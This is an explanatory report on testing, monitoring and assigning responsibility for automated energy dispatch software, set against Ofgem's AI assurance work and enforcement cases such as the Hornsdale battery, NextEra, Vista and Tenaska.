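Ofgem told NESO to preserve emails, chat messages, phone records, call recordings and the version histories of shared documents, as well as its operational logs. An aggregator that records only its software's decisions would lack these kinds of evidence about its staff.

NESO staff who work separately from its executives are carrying out the review, and an Ofgem-led group oversees them. Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), a critical blog post, objects to NESO doing the initial fact-finding. It also relays a claim that NESO staff were rerunning models to make the grid appear to have been secure on 23 June. The claim is unproven, and rerunning models is a normal part of reviewing an event. An outsider can tell whether a rerun is misleading only if the original inputs and results survive and the analyst lists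 every change.

Fintan Slye resigned as NESO's chief executive on 3 December. The same day, the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that later analysis suggested NESO's reserves during the heatwave may have been below the required level. Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) notes that this revised earlier assurances to ministers. The review team is due to send Ofgem its final report by 11 December, and Ofgem expects to publish, by 31 January 2027, its conclusions on whether the grid was secure.

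## Testing the arrangement before and after launch

Before new software controls any devices, engineers can test it on the same saved inputs that investigators use to replay old decisions. Suppose the example aggregator wants to replace optimiser 8.4 with version 9.0, which learns when each driver usually leaves. The head of engineering is accountable for the change and must decide how much evidence to require before version 9.0 controls 60,000 devices.

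### Five stages of a launch

Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) recommends expanding an application's authority as evidence accumulates. A company might start by running a controlled trial, having the software only make recommendations, or limiting it to a short list of actions. The table shows one way to do this for a dispatch fleet, with illustrative thresholds.

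| Stage | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on a year of past data | No plan breaks a hard limit, and no more cars miss their targets than under version 8.4 | Engineers find a breach they cannot explain |
| Simulation with 300 injected faults | Every fault ends in a permitted setpoint or the fallback schedule | One fault gets past every layer |
| 30 days beside the live system, without control | The guardrail would have changed fewer than one setpoint in 10,000 | Live data contain a problem that the simulation left out |
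| 90 days in control of 1% of devices, with tight limits | No hard limit breaks, promises hold as well as in the rest of the fleet, and a practice stop works | Any hard limit breaks, or a stop or fallback fails |
| 10% of devices, then 30%, then all | Each step matches the results of the one before | The same failures occur, or the model changes materially |

The head of engineering should set the thresholds before the results come in, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. Version 9.0 needs the head of engineering's approval to move to the next stage, but the duty manager can send it back a stage at any time. Version 8.4 therefore has to stay ready to take over.

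Replaying a year takes 105,120 runs. At 31 seconds each, one computer would need 38 days, but 52 computers replaying one week each would finish in 17 hours. The software must receive each reading only at the point in the replay when it originally arrived, because a corrected meter reading that came in three months later would give version 9.0 information that no live system could have. Engineers should also keep several difficult weeks out of the data they use to tune the software.

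Past data contain few serious faults, so engineers add some in the second stage. They might freeze the price at £1.00 per kWh, delay battery readings by three hours or take offline a cloud service that 4,000 batteries depend on. They should also combine faults, since a storm can cut connections and raise prices on the same evening. If all 300 faults end safely, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar faults would end unsafely. This result doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought of, which is a good reason to let people outside the engineering team choose some of the tests.

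In the third stage, version 9.0 runs in shadow mode on live data while version 8.4 keeps control. This can expose problems such as late messages, but not how version 9.0's small errors would add up. If version 9.0 would have drained a battery to 2 kWh by 18:00 but version 8.4 has left it at 6 kWh, version 9.0 calculates its next step from 6 kWh. Engineers therefore also need to simulate the battery levels that version 9.0's setpoints would have produced.

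The fourth stage gives version 9.0 real control over 200 batteries, 300 chargers and 100 heat pumps. The aggregator might double the batteries' reserve to 4 kWh and tell the software to finish charging each car an hour early. The rest of the fleet has the same weather and prices on the same nights, so it is a good comparison if the aggregator picks the 600 devices at random rather than from its own staff's homes. The aggregator should also add a few whole streets, because a random 1% would rarely put two devices behind the same network cap.

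Even a perfect test result does not rule out failures at full scale. If all 300 cars charge every night for 90 nights and none misses its target, the true rate of missed targets could still be as high as one in 9,000. In a fleet of 30,000 cars, that would be about three uncharged cars a night. A test of 600 devices with a total rating of 3.3 MW also cannot show what happens when 210 MW of chargers start together. The aggregator should keep the ramp limit tight as the fleet grows. At each step it should either add devices or loosen limits, because if it did both and the results got worse, it would not know which change was responsible.

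Testing continues once version 9.0 controls everything. Frontier Economics distinguishes monitoring, which means checking whether a system performs as expected, from review, which means reconsidering whether the company's original choice is still right. It suggests that companies decide in advance what would prompt a review, such as new permissions, worse results for one group of customers, or a failure at another company with the same supplier. A contract clause on disclosing known failures should therefore cover the supplier's other fleets.

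### What to measure, and how the figures mislead

Frontier Economics lists measures that a company could use for trading or system operation, including limit breaches, overrides and successful fallback. The table defines these and three others for the example fleet.

| Measure | What to count | How a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit breaches | Runs in which meters show a breach of a hard limit, out of all runs | Missing readings hide breaches, and a looser limit removes them |
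| Guardrail interventions | Setpoints that the guardrail changed, out of all that the optimiser proposed | The guardrail may have stopped working |
| Overrides | Decisions that customers or staff replaced, in separate totals | Supervisors may be inattentive, or customers may not know about the override |
| Missed customer promises | Cars, batteries and homes that fell short of the customer's own setting | The company may have left out early departures and impossible requests |
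| Time to stop | Minutes from the start of a fault until the last device stops following a bad setpoint | The clock may start only when somebody presses the button |
| Successful fallback | Devices that followed the fallback schedule within their limits, out of all that should have | Devices that never report back may drop out of the count |

Reports need to show breaches and guardrail interventions side by side, because a fleet with no breaches may have a good optimiser or a poor one that the guardrail keeps correcting, as in the New York battery simulation by Chen and colleagues. In the second case, a single guardrail fault would lead to many breaches.

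The measured time to stop depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Suppose a fault begins at 17:30, an alarm sounds at 17:34, the duty manager presses stop at 17:37 and the last connected battery responds at 17:39. A few disconnected batteries keep following their faulty setpoints until these expire at 17:45. The company could truthfully report that its stop takes two minutes, even though some households had a faulty setpoint for 15 minutes.

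Measuring fallback has a similar problem. If 4,000 batteries lose their connection and 3,800 later send records showing that they followed the fallback schedule, the success rate is 95%. It rises to 100% if the company ignores the 200 that sent nothing, even though those are the most likely to have failed.

An average failure rate can also hide repeated failures for the same drivers. If 30 of 30,000 cars miss their charging targets each night, the rate is 0.1%. If the failures are spread evenly, each driver has a problem about once in three years, but if the same 30 cars fail every night, perhaps because the software misreads one model, their drivers never get the charge they asked for. Frontier Economics recommends checking how errors are distributed, including among vulnerable customers.

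#### Testing the reviewers

The number of staff overrides is the hardest figure to interpret. Suppose duty managers reject two of the 1,440 half-hourly plans in a month. There were probably about three bad plans if managers notice 75% of them, but about 20 if they notice 10%, in which case about 18 went through. The number of overrides therefore means little until the company has measured the detection rate, for example by adding simulated faults to the display.

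Frontier Economics makes the general argument that having human review does not show that the review works. Reviewers may defer to the software, share its biases, or lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Frontier Economics recommends testing what human involvement changes in practice. The example aggregator could replay every plan that a duty manager rejected and compare the likely result with what happened. If most rejections made things worse, a high override rate would also be a bad sign.

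### What 90 days without a breach can prove

Suppose the whole fleet runs for 90 days without breaking a hard limit. At 288 runs a day, that is 25,920 successful runs. If each run has the same chance *p* of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

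(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 25,920 runs, the bound is 3/25,920, or one breach in 8,640 runs, which the fleet completes in 30 days. Ninety days without a breach therefore cannot rule out a rate of one breach a month. The aggregator would need three years without a breach to rule out a rate above one a year. A single breach during the 90 days would raise the bound to about one every 19 days.

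The calculation also understates how often breaches could occur, because consecutive runs are not independent. They share the same weather, forecasts and software, so breaches tend to come in groups. Suppose a typical fault lasts six hours and causes a breach in each of 72 runs. The 90 clean days then rule out only rates above one such episode every 30 days. At that rate, one run in 120 would have a breach, rather than one in 8,640.

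Rare weather weakens the evidence further. If a certain kind of storm arrives once every two years on average, a 90-day trial has only a 12% chance of including one. Software that fails in every such storm would pass 88% of trials. Running the optimiser every minute would produce five times as many runs but no more storms. The aggregator has to test these storms in simulation and keep its limits tight during the first real one.

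Frequent updates cause a different problem. If the supplier releases a new model every two weeks and the old results no longer apply, the aggregator never has more than 14 days of evidence. Even if there are no breaches in that time, this can only rule out a rate higher than about one every five days. Small changes may not require starting from scratch, but the head of engineering should have to explain why the old evidence still counts.

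A company can also get its 90 clean days by luck if it keeps trying. If a fleet has a breach every 30 days on average and the company restarts the count after each one, it will take an average of about 19 months and 19 breaches to get a clean run of 90 days. The company's report should therefore cover the whole trial, including the failed attempts.

Near misses happen more often than breaches, so they provide evidence sooner. A near miss is best defined as a forbidden setpoint that got past every layer except the last. Being close to a limit is a poor definition because optimisers often run batteries down to their reserve on purpose. If the last layer is the device's own firmware and it blocked 12 forbidden setpoints in a month, the layers above it failed 12 times, even though no battery was damaged.

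### Ofgem's work on AI assurance

No British rule states how many clean days are enough. In June 2026, Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) invited evidence on how energy companies show that their AI systems work safely and fairly. Ofgem uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets relevant criteria, from design and testing to monitoring and periodic review. Possible methods include stress tests, decision logs, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The call for evidence covers the whole system's behaviour as well as the model's performance, so for a dispatch fleet it would include the guardrails and the people at the control desk.

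From its first conversations with the industry, Ofgem identified five possible gaps:

- Companies differ in how mature and consistent their AI governance and assurance are.
- They do not agree on what counts as enough evidence of good outcomes.
- They have few ways to monitor an AI system's performance in real time.
- Their checks on data vary in quality.
- They find it hard to fit AI into existing safety and operating procedures.

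The disagreement about evidence matters most at launch. One aggregator could give new software control of its whole fleet after a week of replay, another could spend six months on the five stages, and both could call their approach proportionate.

Ofgem's call for input closed on 12 August and created no new requirements. Its later consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, proposes good-practice guidance that, like Ofgem's existing AI guidance, would not add legal duties.

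Two economics consultancies differ in their responses on how specific Ofgem should be. Oxera wants quantitative boundaries based on risk instead of vague requirements such as "algorithmic fairness". It also calls for continuous monitoring and tests on messy, real-world data rather than static audits, and for clearer accountability between energy companies and their AI suppliers. Frontier Economics opposes universal error rates and a new assurance regime before the evidence justifies one. It wants each company to explain which alternatives it considered, why it chose its approach and what would make it intervene.

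Frontier Economics is right that a single error rate would not suit dispatch, because a house that is 0.1 °C too cold and an overheated cable would each count as one breach. But if each company also chooses its own definitions, nobody can compare the companies. Ofgem could standardise the definitions and let companies set their own thresholds, except where a breach could endanger people. Standard definitions would also help Ofgem detect faults that affect a few customers at each of many companies, which Frontier Economics says may be visible only to Ofgem. For example, Ofgem can add up the uncharged cars across ten fleets only if all ten count them the same way.

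#### The AI Reg Lab

Ofgem also runs the AI Reg Lab, which it describes as a table-top exercise. A company presents a real or hypothetical use of AI, and a panel of independent experts discusses the risks and rules with the company. The published findings are therefore participants' opinions, not measurements, and Ofgem does not adopt them as its own policy.

Neither the February nor the July 2026 round concerned dispatch, but an aggregator needs everything that participants asked for in February. That round was about a generative AI system that would organise old records of network equipment and fill in missing information. According to Ofgem, participants wanted proof that it worked reliably with incomplete data, a full trail of what it had changed and why, operators with the skills to challenge it, and consistent checks on outside suppliers.

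Ofgem reports that participants in the July round, which dealt with investment decisions, concluded that AI should support decisions, not make them. An aggregator can follow that principle when choosing a new objective or model, but not when setting millions of setpoints a day. For those setpoints, it has to show that the limits and guardrails work without a person in the loop, which a table-top discussion cannot test.

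#### The technical sandbox

Ofgem's planned technical sandbox will let selected companies test AI systems on representative, anonymised or synthetic data, in an environment separate from live operations. In June, the *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) confirmed a 12-month pilot, after 32 responses. A licensee, market participant or operator of essential services must lead each project, and software suppliers can join as partners. Taking part does not amount to regulatory approval.

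Respondents asked Ofgem to test whole workflows, not just models, and to include rare situations. The sandbox could therefore host the replay and fault-injection stages of a launch. The results will depend on the quality of the simulation. The IET, a professional body for engineers, pointed out that the sandbox needs suitable digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real equipment. A simulated battery that always responded correctly would make any stop command look reliable. For live trials, Ofgem has a separate scheme, the Energy Regulation Sandbox, which can relax some rules.

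Ofgem planned to open applications in late autumn 2026 and start the first tests in early 2027. It does not appear to have announced the launch by early December. It expects to publish the lessons by the end of 2027, about three months before the load control licence becomes compulsory. Aggregators that apply for a licence in spring 2027 will have to design their tests without those lessons.

### New York's inquiry and the shortage of independent audits

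Regulators have only recently begun to ask energy companies systematically what AI they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The order starts an inquiry, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities will have to file twice a year.

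The commission has not yet said which controls are missing. In its order, it warns of general risks to the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure, including misconfiguration, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness". The first inventories were due in mid-November, and the commission does not appear to have published an assessment of them.

Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding faulty equipment early, but did not mention controlling customers' devices. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so it could include a battery optimiser. But the order applies to utilities. An aggregator's software might appear in an inventory if a utility pays for the service, though the utility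 may know little about how the aggregator tests it.

There is little independent evidence about aggregators. EnergyHub and the companies in the CrowdFlex trial had an interest in the results, and Burlig and colleagues studied whether drivers would sign up, not how well the software stayed within its limits. Outsiders therefore have little basis for comparing aggregators' breach rates, stopping times or success with fallback schedules.

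An aggregator could pay for an audit without waiting for a regulator. The auditor might pick 300 past runs at random, replay them and compare the results with the meter readings. If all 300 have complete records and no unexplained differences, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs have such a problem. The auditor should choose the runs, because the aggregator could leave out its worst nights. A replay would not test the people or the stop command, so the auditor should also inject a fault into a small group of devices without warning the control desk, and time how long the last one takes to stop.

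## Investigating a failure and assigning responsibility

Unlike an auditor who injects a fault, people investigating a real failure don't start out knowing its cause, and they are also trying to limit the damage. They need to work in a sensible order, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

### The order of work after an incident

Suppose a device maker updates the firmware in 4,000 of the example fleet's batteries one night. From then on, each battery reports 2 kWh more than it holds. The optimiser should leave a 2 kWh reserve in each one, but the next evening it drains them all. At 19:00 the power fails in 300 of these homes, and customers ring to say they have no backup.

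| Step | When | Who | In this incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the fleet safe | Within minutes | Duty manager | Stop all 4,000 batteries from discharging |
| Preserve records | Before any repair | Head of engineering | Copy the batteries' own logs and suspend routine deletion |
| Inform NESO and customers | Within the hour | Head of trading; customer director | Correct the plans sent to NESO; tell households that their battery is empty |
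| Replay the decision | Next day | Investigator from outside the engineering team | Rerun the evening with the reported and the true energy levels |
| Find the first control that failed | Within a week | The same investigator | Check each control in the order in which the fault reached it |
| Compensate | Within two weeks | Customer director | Pay the 300 households without waiting for claims |
| Change the limits | Before the batteries return to the market | Owner of each limit | Require a test after every firmware update |

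The duty manager's first action must not depend on the faulty part. The usual fallback schedule would let each battery supply its own home until it reached its reserve, but the battery would use the same wrong reading to determine when that happened. Stopping all discharge is safer. The batteries can then recharge in groups, because 4,000 of them charging at once at 5 kW each would add 20 MW to the evening peak.

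Reinstalling the old firmware would probably fix the fault, but it could erase the log inside each battery, so engineers should copy the logs first. The aggregator should also ask the maker to keep its records of the update, and should save staff messages and call recordings, as Ofgem required of NESO in 2026.

NESO needs to know how much capacity has been lost and for how long. Customers also need to know how long a failure will last. On 9 August 2021, New Zealand's system operator ordered cuts that left more than 34,000 households without power, according to MBIE's government inquiry report, *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021*. MBIE found that the expected length of the cut was the most useful information for customers, especially those who depend on electricity for medical reasons, but that it was mostly unavailable on the night. In Britain, Ofgem will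 require flexibility service providers to act quickly when they make a mistake. It also suggests that they publish a statement of who is responsible for complaints.

Replaying the evening with the reported readings reproduces the recorded plan, so the optimiser planned correctly for the data it received. Replaying it with the readings corrected by 2 kWh leaves every battery with its reserve. The data therefore caused the failure, and the investigator can look for the first control that should have caught the error. The first was the maker's release test, which missed it. The aggregator had not set up a check comparing each battery's reported energy with its meter, which would have shown 2 kWh appearing overnight in batteries that had not charged. The maker has to explain the update, and the aggregator's head of engineering has to explain the missing check. Households can hold the aggregator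 to account for both. An investigator who started with the duty manager could easily stop there and make that person the "liability sponge" that critics describe.

The other 3,700 households also had no backup that evening, but their power stayed on. The aggregator may not owe them money, but it should still tell them what happened.

After the repair, a battery should stay out of the market until its readings have matched its meter through a full charge and discharge. The head of grid operations then approves the restart. New safeguards also need testing at full scale. Scoop's *Authority publishes initial review into 9 August outages* reports that New Zealand's system operator used a tool in August 2021 that had never been used in a national event outside annual staff training. The *9 August 2021 demand management event Phase 2 Report* from the country's regulator, the Electricity Authority,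 found nothing to contradict the inquiry's view that the disconnections were "entirely avoidable", because consumers had enough flexible demand to keep the system running.

### The Hornsdale battery

The best-documented failure of this kind involved one very large battery, the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia. It had a capacity of 100 MW in 2019 and earned most of its revenue from grid services, which included standing by to respond automatically if a power station or line failed. The Federal Court of Australia's account in *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022) rests on facts that the regulator and the battery's owner agreed on.

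At 10:05 on 23 July 2019, Tesla, which the owner had hired to help run and maintain the battery, updated the battery's firmware. The update raised a setting called droop from 1.7%, the value the owner had agreed with the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), to 3.7%. A higher droop makes the battery respond less strongly to a change in frequency.

The court's figures fit a simple formula for the battery's response in megawatts:

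P = 100 (Δf − 0.15) / (50 d)

Here Δf is how far the frequency has moved from 50 hertz, 0.15 hertz is the edge of the normal band and d is the droop. When the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz, a droop of 1.7% gives 41 MW and one of 3.7% gives 19 MW. The battery could therefore deliver only 46% of what its owner was selling. It would have reached 41 MW only if the frequency had fallen to 49.09 hertz, close to the level at which customers are likely to lose supply.

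Nobody noticed the fault for 11 weeks after the update, because a battery on standby looks the same whether or not it can deliver power. On 9 October, a large coal unit at Kogan Creek in Queensland stopped unexpectedly and the battery responded too weakly. AEMO analysed the event and told the owner on 12 November, 112 days after the update. Tesla corrected the setting two days later and identified the update as the cause on 20 November.

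By then the owner had failed to comply with 185,738 of AEMO's 197,508 instructions for these services. The court treated the breaches as a single course of conduct and ordered the owner to pay A$900,000, plus A$30,000 in costs. The owner had already repaid A$3.38 million of the A$6.43 million it had received for the services in that period. Tesla was not a party to the case.

The judgment's reasoning comes close to a duty to know, although it does not set one out separately. A company that sells these services must make sure its equipment can deliver them. The owner's compliance programme checked the battery's response only after major events. The owner had not identified changes to frequency settings as a risk, so it did not test the battery after the update and, in the court's words, "did not know whether or not it could satisfy the offers". The judge accepted that such failures are hard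 to detect until the grid needs the service, and that the penalty should therefore encourage companies to check in advance.

In mitigation, the owner pointed out that the breaches were inadvertent and caused no actual loss, and that senior managers were not involved. Their lack of involvement reduces the blame but also suggests that no one senior was looking after the setting. The owner has since added tests after firmware updates, real-time alarms and at least weekly checks of how the battery responds to ordinary frequency changes. Weekly checks would probably have revealed the fault within days, even if no coal unit had failed.

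The prosecution surprised many people in the industry. RenewEconomy's *AER sues Hornsdale battery*, written before the judgment, argues that the regulator was making an example of a battery that had helped when a coal unit tripped. It was the coal unit's 17th trip in two years, no customer lost power, and the regulator had fined one coal generator only A$20,000 for each failure to provide similar services. According to the Australian Energy Regulator, its chair, Clare Savage, said when the court imposed the penalty that it was vital that companies "do what they say they can do" as the grid comes to rely on wind and solar. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it does not explain why the owner left a setting untested for 16 weeks while selling a service that depended on it.

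### Failures in California, Texas and Britain

In California, the rules changed while the software stayed the same, unlike at Hornsdale, where the software had changed. Subsidiaries of the energy company NextEra ran sites where a battery and a solar farm shared a grid connection too small for both at full power. At the McCoy site, for example, 230 MW of batteries and 250 MW of solar panels shared a 250 MW connection. When their combined output neared the limit, the control software cut the battery's output so that the solar farm could keep selling. In December 2021, the state's system operator, CAISO, banned this whenever the battery was being paid to provide certain grid services. NextEra did not know about the new rule and left the software as it was.

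The *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) from FERC, the US energy regulator, records that the batteries broke the rule in 3,835 five-minute intervals between January 2022 and September 2023. CAISO's market monitor referred the case to FERC in April 2023, about 15 months after that period began. The companies admitted the violations, returned the $381,724 that the solar farms should not have earned, and paid a $105,000 penalty. They must also report on their compliance, including staff training. The software had correctly enforced the connection limit throughout, but the company had nobody whose job was to read changes to the market's rules and pass them to the engineers.

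#### A limit that worked, at a price

An automatic limit did protect the grid in another Californian case. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) with Vista Energy Storage, issued two days earlier under the same title, concerns a battery that could store 40 MWh. Each morning, Vista could forecast how much energy the battery would hold at midnight. On 33 days in the summer of 2022, Vista forecast 4 MWh or less, although it had already sold a service for the last hour of the day that would keep the battery at around 20 MWh. Because of the low forecasts, CAISO's market software awarded Vista contracts to absorb up to 40 MW from midnight, which it would not have awarded to a battery holding 20 MWh.

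CAISO's system also has a limit that keeps a battery's charge at a level that lets it deliver what its owner has sold. To stay within this limit, the system repeatedly discharged Vista's battery to make room for charging. The limit worked as intended, but CAISO had to buy the discharged energy at Vista's asking price, which was often above the market price. Vista received about $1.49 million in these top-up payments and $185,000 for the contracts.

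The market's rules require bids to reflect everything a company knows or should know. Vista agreed to the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation. It returned $1.67 million and paid a $1 million penalty. CAISO changed the payment rule, effective 20 September 2022. An operator that relies on an automatic limit therefore also needs to check who gets paid when that limit applies.

#### Answering for other companies' data

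Tenaska Power Services submits offers and relays instructions for power plants in Texas that it does not own, operate or control. During a severe winter storm in February 2021, it received wrong figures from some of these plants for how much power they could sustain, and passed them to the grid operator. The plants received payments for reserves on the basis of these figures. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Settlement Agreement Relating to Tenaska Power Services Co.'s Alleged Violations* (2025), Tenaska noticed the overpayment and offered to refund it before any regulator acted, but the grid operator's dispute process did not allow that. Tenaska agreed to return $28.2 million and pay a penalty of $353,500, in an order that came more than four years after the storm.

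The same settlement covers a simpler error. The grid operator had authorised two large electricity users to provide reserve services for 90 days, until 18 September 2018. Because of a clerical oversight, Tenaska kept assigning them the services until October 2021. Its software now compares each user's authorisation, including the expiry date, with live data and alerts staff if the authorisation has lapsed.

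#### When a charging service loses its connection

Customers of home charging services rarely get a public investigation. OVO, the supplier in the CrowdFlex trial, pays drivers credits when it manages their charging, partly through Ohme's chargers. In a forum post, *Charge Anytime and Ohme connection issue update*, Bradley_OVO told customers about a connection fault that lasted from 27 May to 2 June 2025. Their charging did not appear on the savings page, and some credits they had earned did not arrive. OVO promised to pay the missing credits by 13 June without anyone having to claim. The post did not give the cause of the fault or the date OVO noticed it. Customers had only one company to deal with, and it accepted the cost without first establishing whose equipment had failed.

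The drivers fared worse the following month, when OVO ended the connection with Ohme. In its *Charge Anytime and Ohme integration update*, OVO told drivers that they would pay their standard electricity rate from 15 July until they connected a compatible car directly. One driver replied that their car was not compatible. A decision about the two companies' systems had moved a cost to the household without any malfunction.

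Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company owns the whole chain. In Cambridge, New Zealand, the local network company switches off water heaters at more than 8,000 properties at peak times by sending signals through the power lines. Cambridge News' *Unit failure has ripple effect* (2019) reports that a unit failed one Saturday night and engineers installed a replacement by 1:30 on Monday morning. The company's chief executive explained the failure publicly, and nobody had to work out whether an app, a cloud service or a device maker was at fault.

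### Which controls made responsibility clear

| Case | Named owner | Limit | Person able to act | Usable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsdale | Yes, the registered company | 1.7% droop, but no check on it | Yes, within two days of hearing about the fault | Yes, though the owner did not use it in time |
| NextEra | Yes, the site companies | Connection limit enforced; new market rule missing | Nobody knew there was a reason to act | Yes, for each five-minute interval |
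| Vista | Yes, the battery's owner | Enforced automatically | Yes, whoever entered the forecast | Yes, forecasts and contracts |
| Tenaska | Yes, but it did not control the plants | Authorisation dates not enforced | Only partly, because the data came from others | Yes, enough to recalculate payments |
| OVO and Ohme | OVO, for the credits | Not published | Not published | Incomplete at first, but enough to pay credits |

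A named owner and a usable record did most to make responsibility clear. In each of the four official cases, market rules had made one company answerable before anything went wrong, and investigators could use the records to count the breaches and calculate what the company owed. Limits and people able to act had more effect on how long the fault lasted and how much harm it did. Hornsdale had both a limit and staff who could restore it in two days, but neither helped until somebody compared the limit with the battery's behaviour.

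"Named owner" in this table means a company. The official documents do not identify the employee responsible for the droop setting, the missed rule change or the midnight forecast. They are good evidence that regulators can hold a company accountable, but they provide no evidence that naming an individual inside the company, as the example aggregator does, would have helped.

The cases are also a biased sample. Regulators can publish such a case only if they can identify a company and prove what happened, so cases with no clear owner or no records are likely to be missing. All four official cases involve companies selling services to a grid operator, which has its own data and a reason to check what it paid for. All four ended in agreement, so nobody tested the facts in a contested trial. Enforcement is uncommon even among large batteries. Modo Energy reports that batteries received more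 notices for missing their dispatch targets than any other technology in Australia's main market in 2025, but that enforcement under the market's rules "remains rare".

When automated dispatch fails a single household, the failure seldom leaves an official record. In *MINI failed to charge last night (Anytime + granny charger)* (2025), a post on OVO's forum, a driver describes waking to find the car at 55% instead of the usual 80%. The software had paused charging in the evening and never resumed. Another forum user supplied the accepted answer. Such posts cannot show how common the problem is. Successful interventions are even less visible, because a regulator has nothing to investigate when a duty manager stops a faulty optimiser in time.

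### Whether the licensed operator should always answer

On one view, these cases leave no gap in responsibility, because whoever holds the licence or registration is always held responsible. The Hornsdale owner paid because of Tesla's update, and Tenaska paid because of other companies' figures. The Australian Energy Regulator reports that in 2025 a court ordered Callide Power Trading, the company registered for a Queensland coal station, to pay A$9 million after one of the station's units failed to meet its performance standards. The accident, in 2021, had cut off 2,300 MW of customer demand. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that FERC's enforcement staff described a similar principle as constant across many of their cases, namely that companies must provide the value they are paid for.

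This rule is quick to apply and does not require victims to understand the software. It also puts the cost on the company that chose the suppliers and can demand tests from them. Although the owner of the Hornsdale battery could not have written Tesla's firmware, it could have tested the battery afterwards.

The opposing view is that a strict rule can punish a company for something it could neither foresee nor prevent. The best support for this is Tenaska's case, in which the Texas commission itself concluded that the company "was unable to prevent the activities of the resources that it represented", and counted this among the violations. If a company could not have acted differently, a penalty gives it little incentive except to charge more or stop representing other people's plants.

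The two sides disagree less if refunds, penalties and explanations are treated as separate questions. A company should refund payment for a service that nobody delivered, even if the company was not at fault. A penalty needs a stronger reason, such as the company's failure to make a check that it could have made. The four settlements roughly fit this approach. The penalty was about 1% of the refund for Tenaska, 27% for Hornsdale, 28% for NextEra and 60% for Vista, which had the most reason to know that its figures were wrong. Three authorities agreed these sums under different laws, and storm prices inflated Tenaska's refund, so the pattern may be partly coincidence. The company that sold the service should have to explain what happened in every case, because it is the only one that everybody affected can find.

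Another approach, used in New Zealand, is to name the participant that caused a sudden fall in frequency. In its *System Operator UFE Causation Report 21 December 2024*, Transpower, the system operator, recommends who should be named the "causer", gives its reasons and lists the information it considered. In May 2025, the regulator, the Electricity Authority, widened the definition of a causer to include all market participants. Its *11 July 2025 under-frequency event* then proposed naming Transpower itself. As system operator, Transpower had departed from its own written instructions about the settings to apply during a planned outage, and the frequency fell to 49.24 hertz. This method can assign responsibility to the organisation that made the mistake, but not to a software supplier that isn't a market participant.

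Every approach leaves some gaps. The strict Australian rule requires a company to deliver what it offers, but Britain's planned load control licence will require only reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. An aggregator that tested its batteries properly but still had an unforeseeable firmware fault might not have breached its licence. It would have to deal with the complaints, but perhaps no company would have to answer to Ofgem for the harm.

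A company can also be responsible for a failure it cannot explain on its own, as when Hornsdale's owner relied on Tesla to find the cause. The problem would be worse with software whose behaviour changes after launch. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that one company may supply the underlying AI model, another may build the agent, and a third may use it, each with separate legal duties. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. If they are right, the company should not be running such an agent at all, regardless of who would be blamed for its drift.

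### Who pays and who explains

Contracts and insurance can move the cost of a failure to another company. Suppose a faulty optimiser release costs the example aggregator £300,000, made up of £180,000 in imbalance charges, £60,000 in payments to customers and a £60,000 penalty. The software supplier has promised to cover losses that its product causes (an indemnity), but the contract caps this at £100,000. The aggregator's insurer covers the remaining charges and customer payments above the first £25,000, but not the penalty.

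| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Software supplier, under the indemnity | £100,000 |
| Insurer | £115,000 |
| Aggregator | £85,000 |

The aggregator bears 28% of the cost but still has to explain the whole failure. It needs the supplier's logs and test results to do so, and the contract should guarantee access to them even if the supplier disputes liability. Otherwise the supplier could pay its £100,000 without disclosing what caused the fault.

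Some consequences are hard to pass on. Svenska kraftnät, Sweden's system operator, has proposed terms under which companies that sell it balancing services could face suspension and termination as well as damages. An indemnity might replace some of the lost income, but it would not get the aggregator back into the market.

Consumer law can give a household a direct claim against a manufacturer, but only for some kinds of harm. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies alongside the AI Act. The directive treats software as a product and covers injury and damage to property. A household could claim for a battery fire, but not for a day's work missed because the car was uncharged.

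Money returned after an investigation may also go to people other than those who lost it. Terra-Gen, which runs wind farms with batteries in California, agreed in April 2026 to return $681,007. CAISO's *Allocation of Disgorged Funds from FERC Order Doc. IN26-2-000* (2026) divides the sum among the companies that schedule power for customers, in proportion to demand between July 2020 and April 2022. A household that has since moved or changed supplier may get nothing. The Texas commission went further with Tenaska's refund by requiring the companies that receive it to reduce retail customers' costs with the money.

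Insurance can delay an explanation, because policies often forbid a company to admit liability without the insurer's consent. An aggregator should therefore agree with its insurer in advance that staff may tell customers the facts. A company can state facts without admitting liability, as Vista did when it agreed to a detailed account of its bids in its settlement but did not admit a violation. The aggregator could likewise tell the 300 households on the evening of the power cut that a firmware update had made their batteries misreport their charge, and agree later with the maker who should pay.
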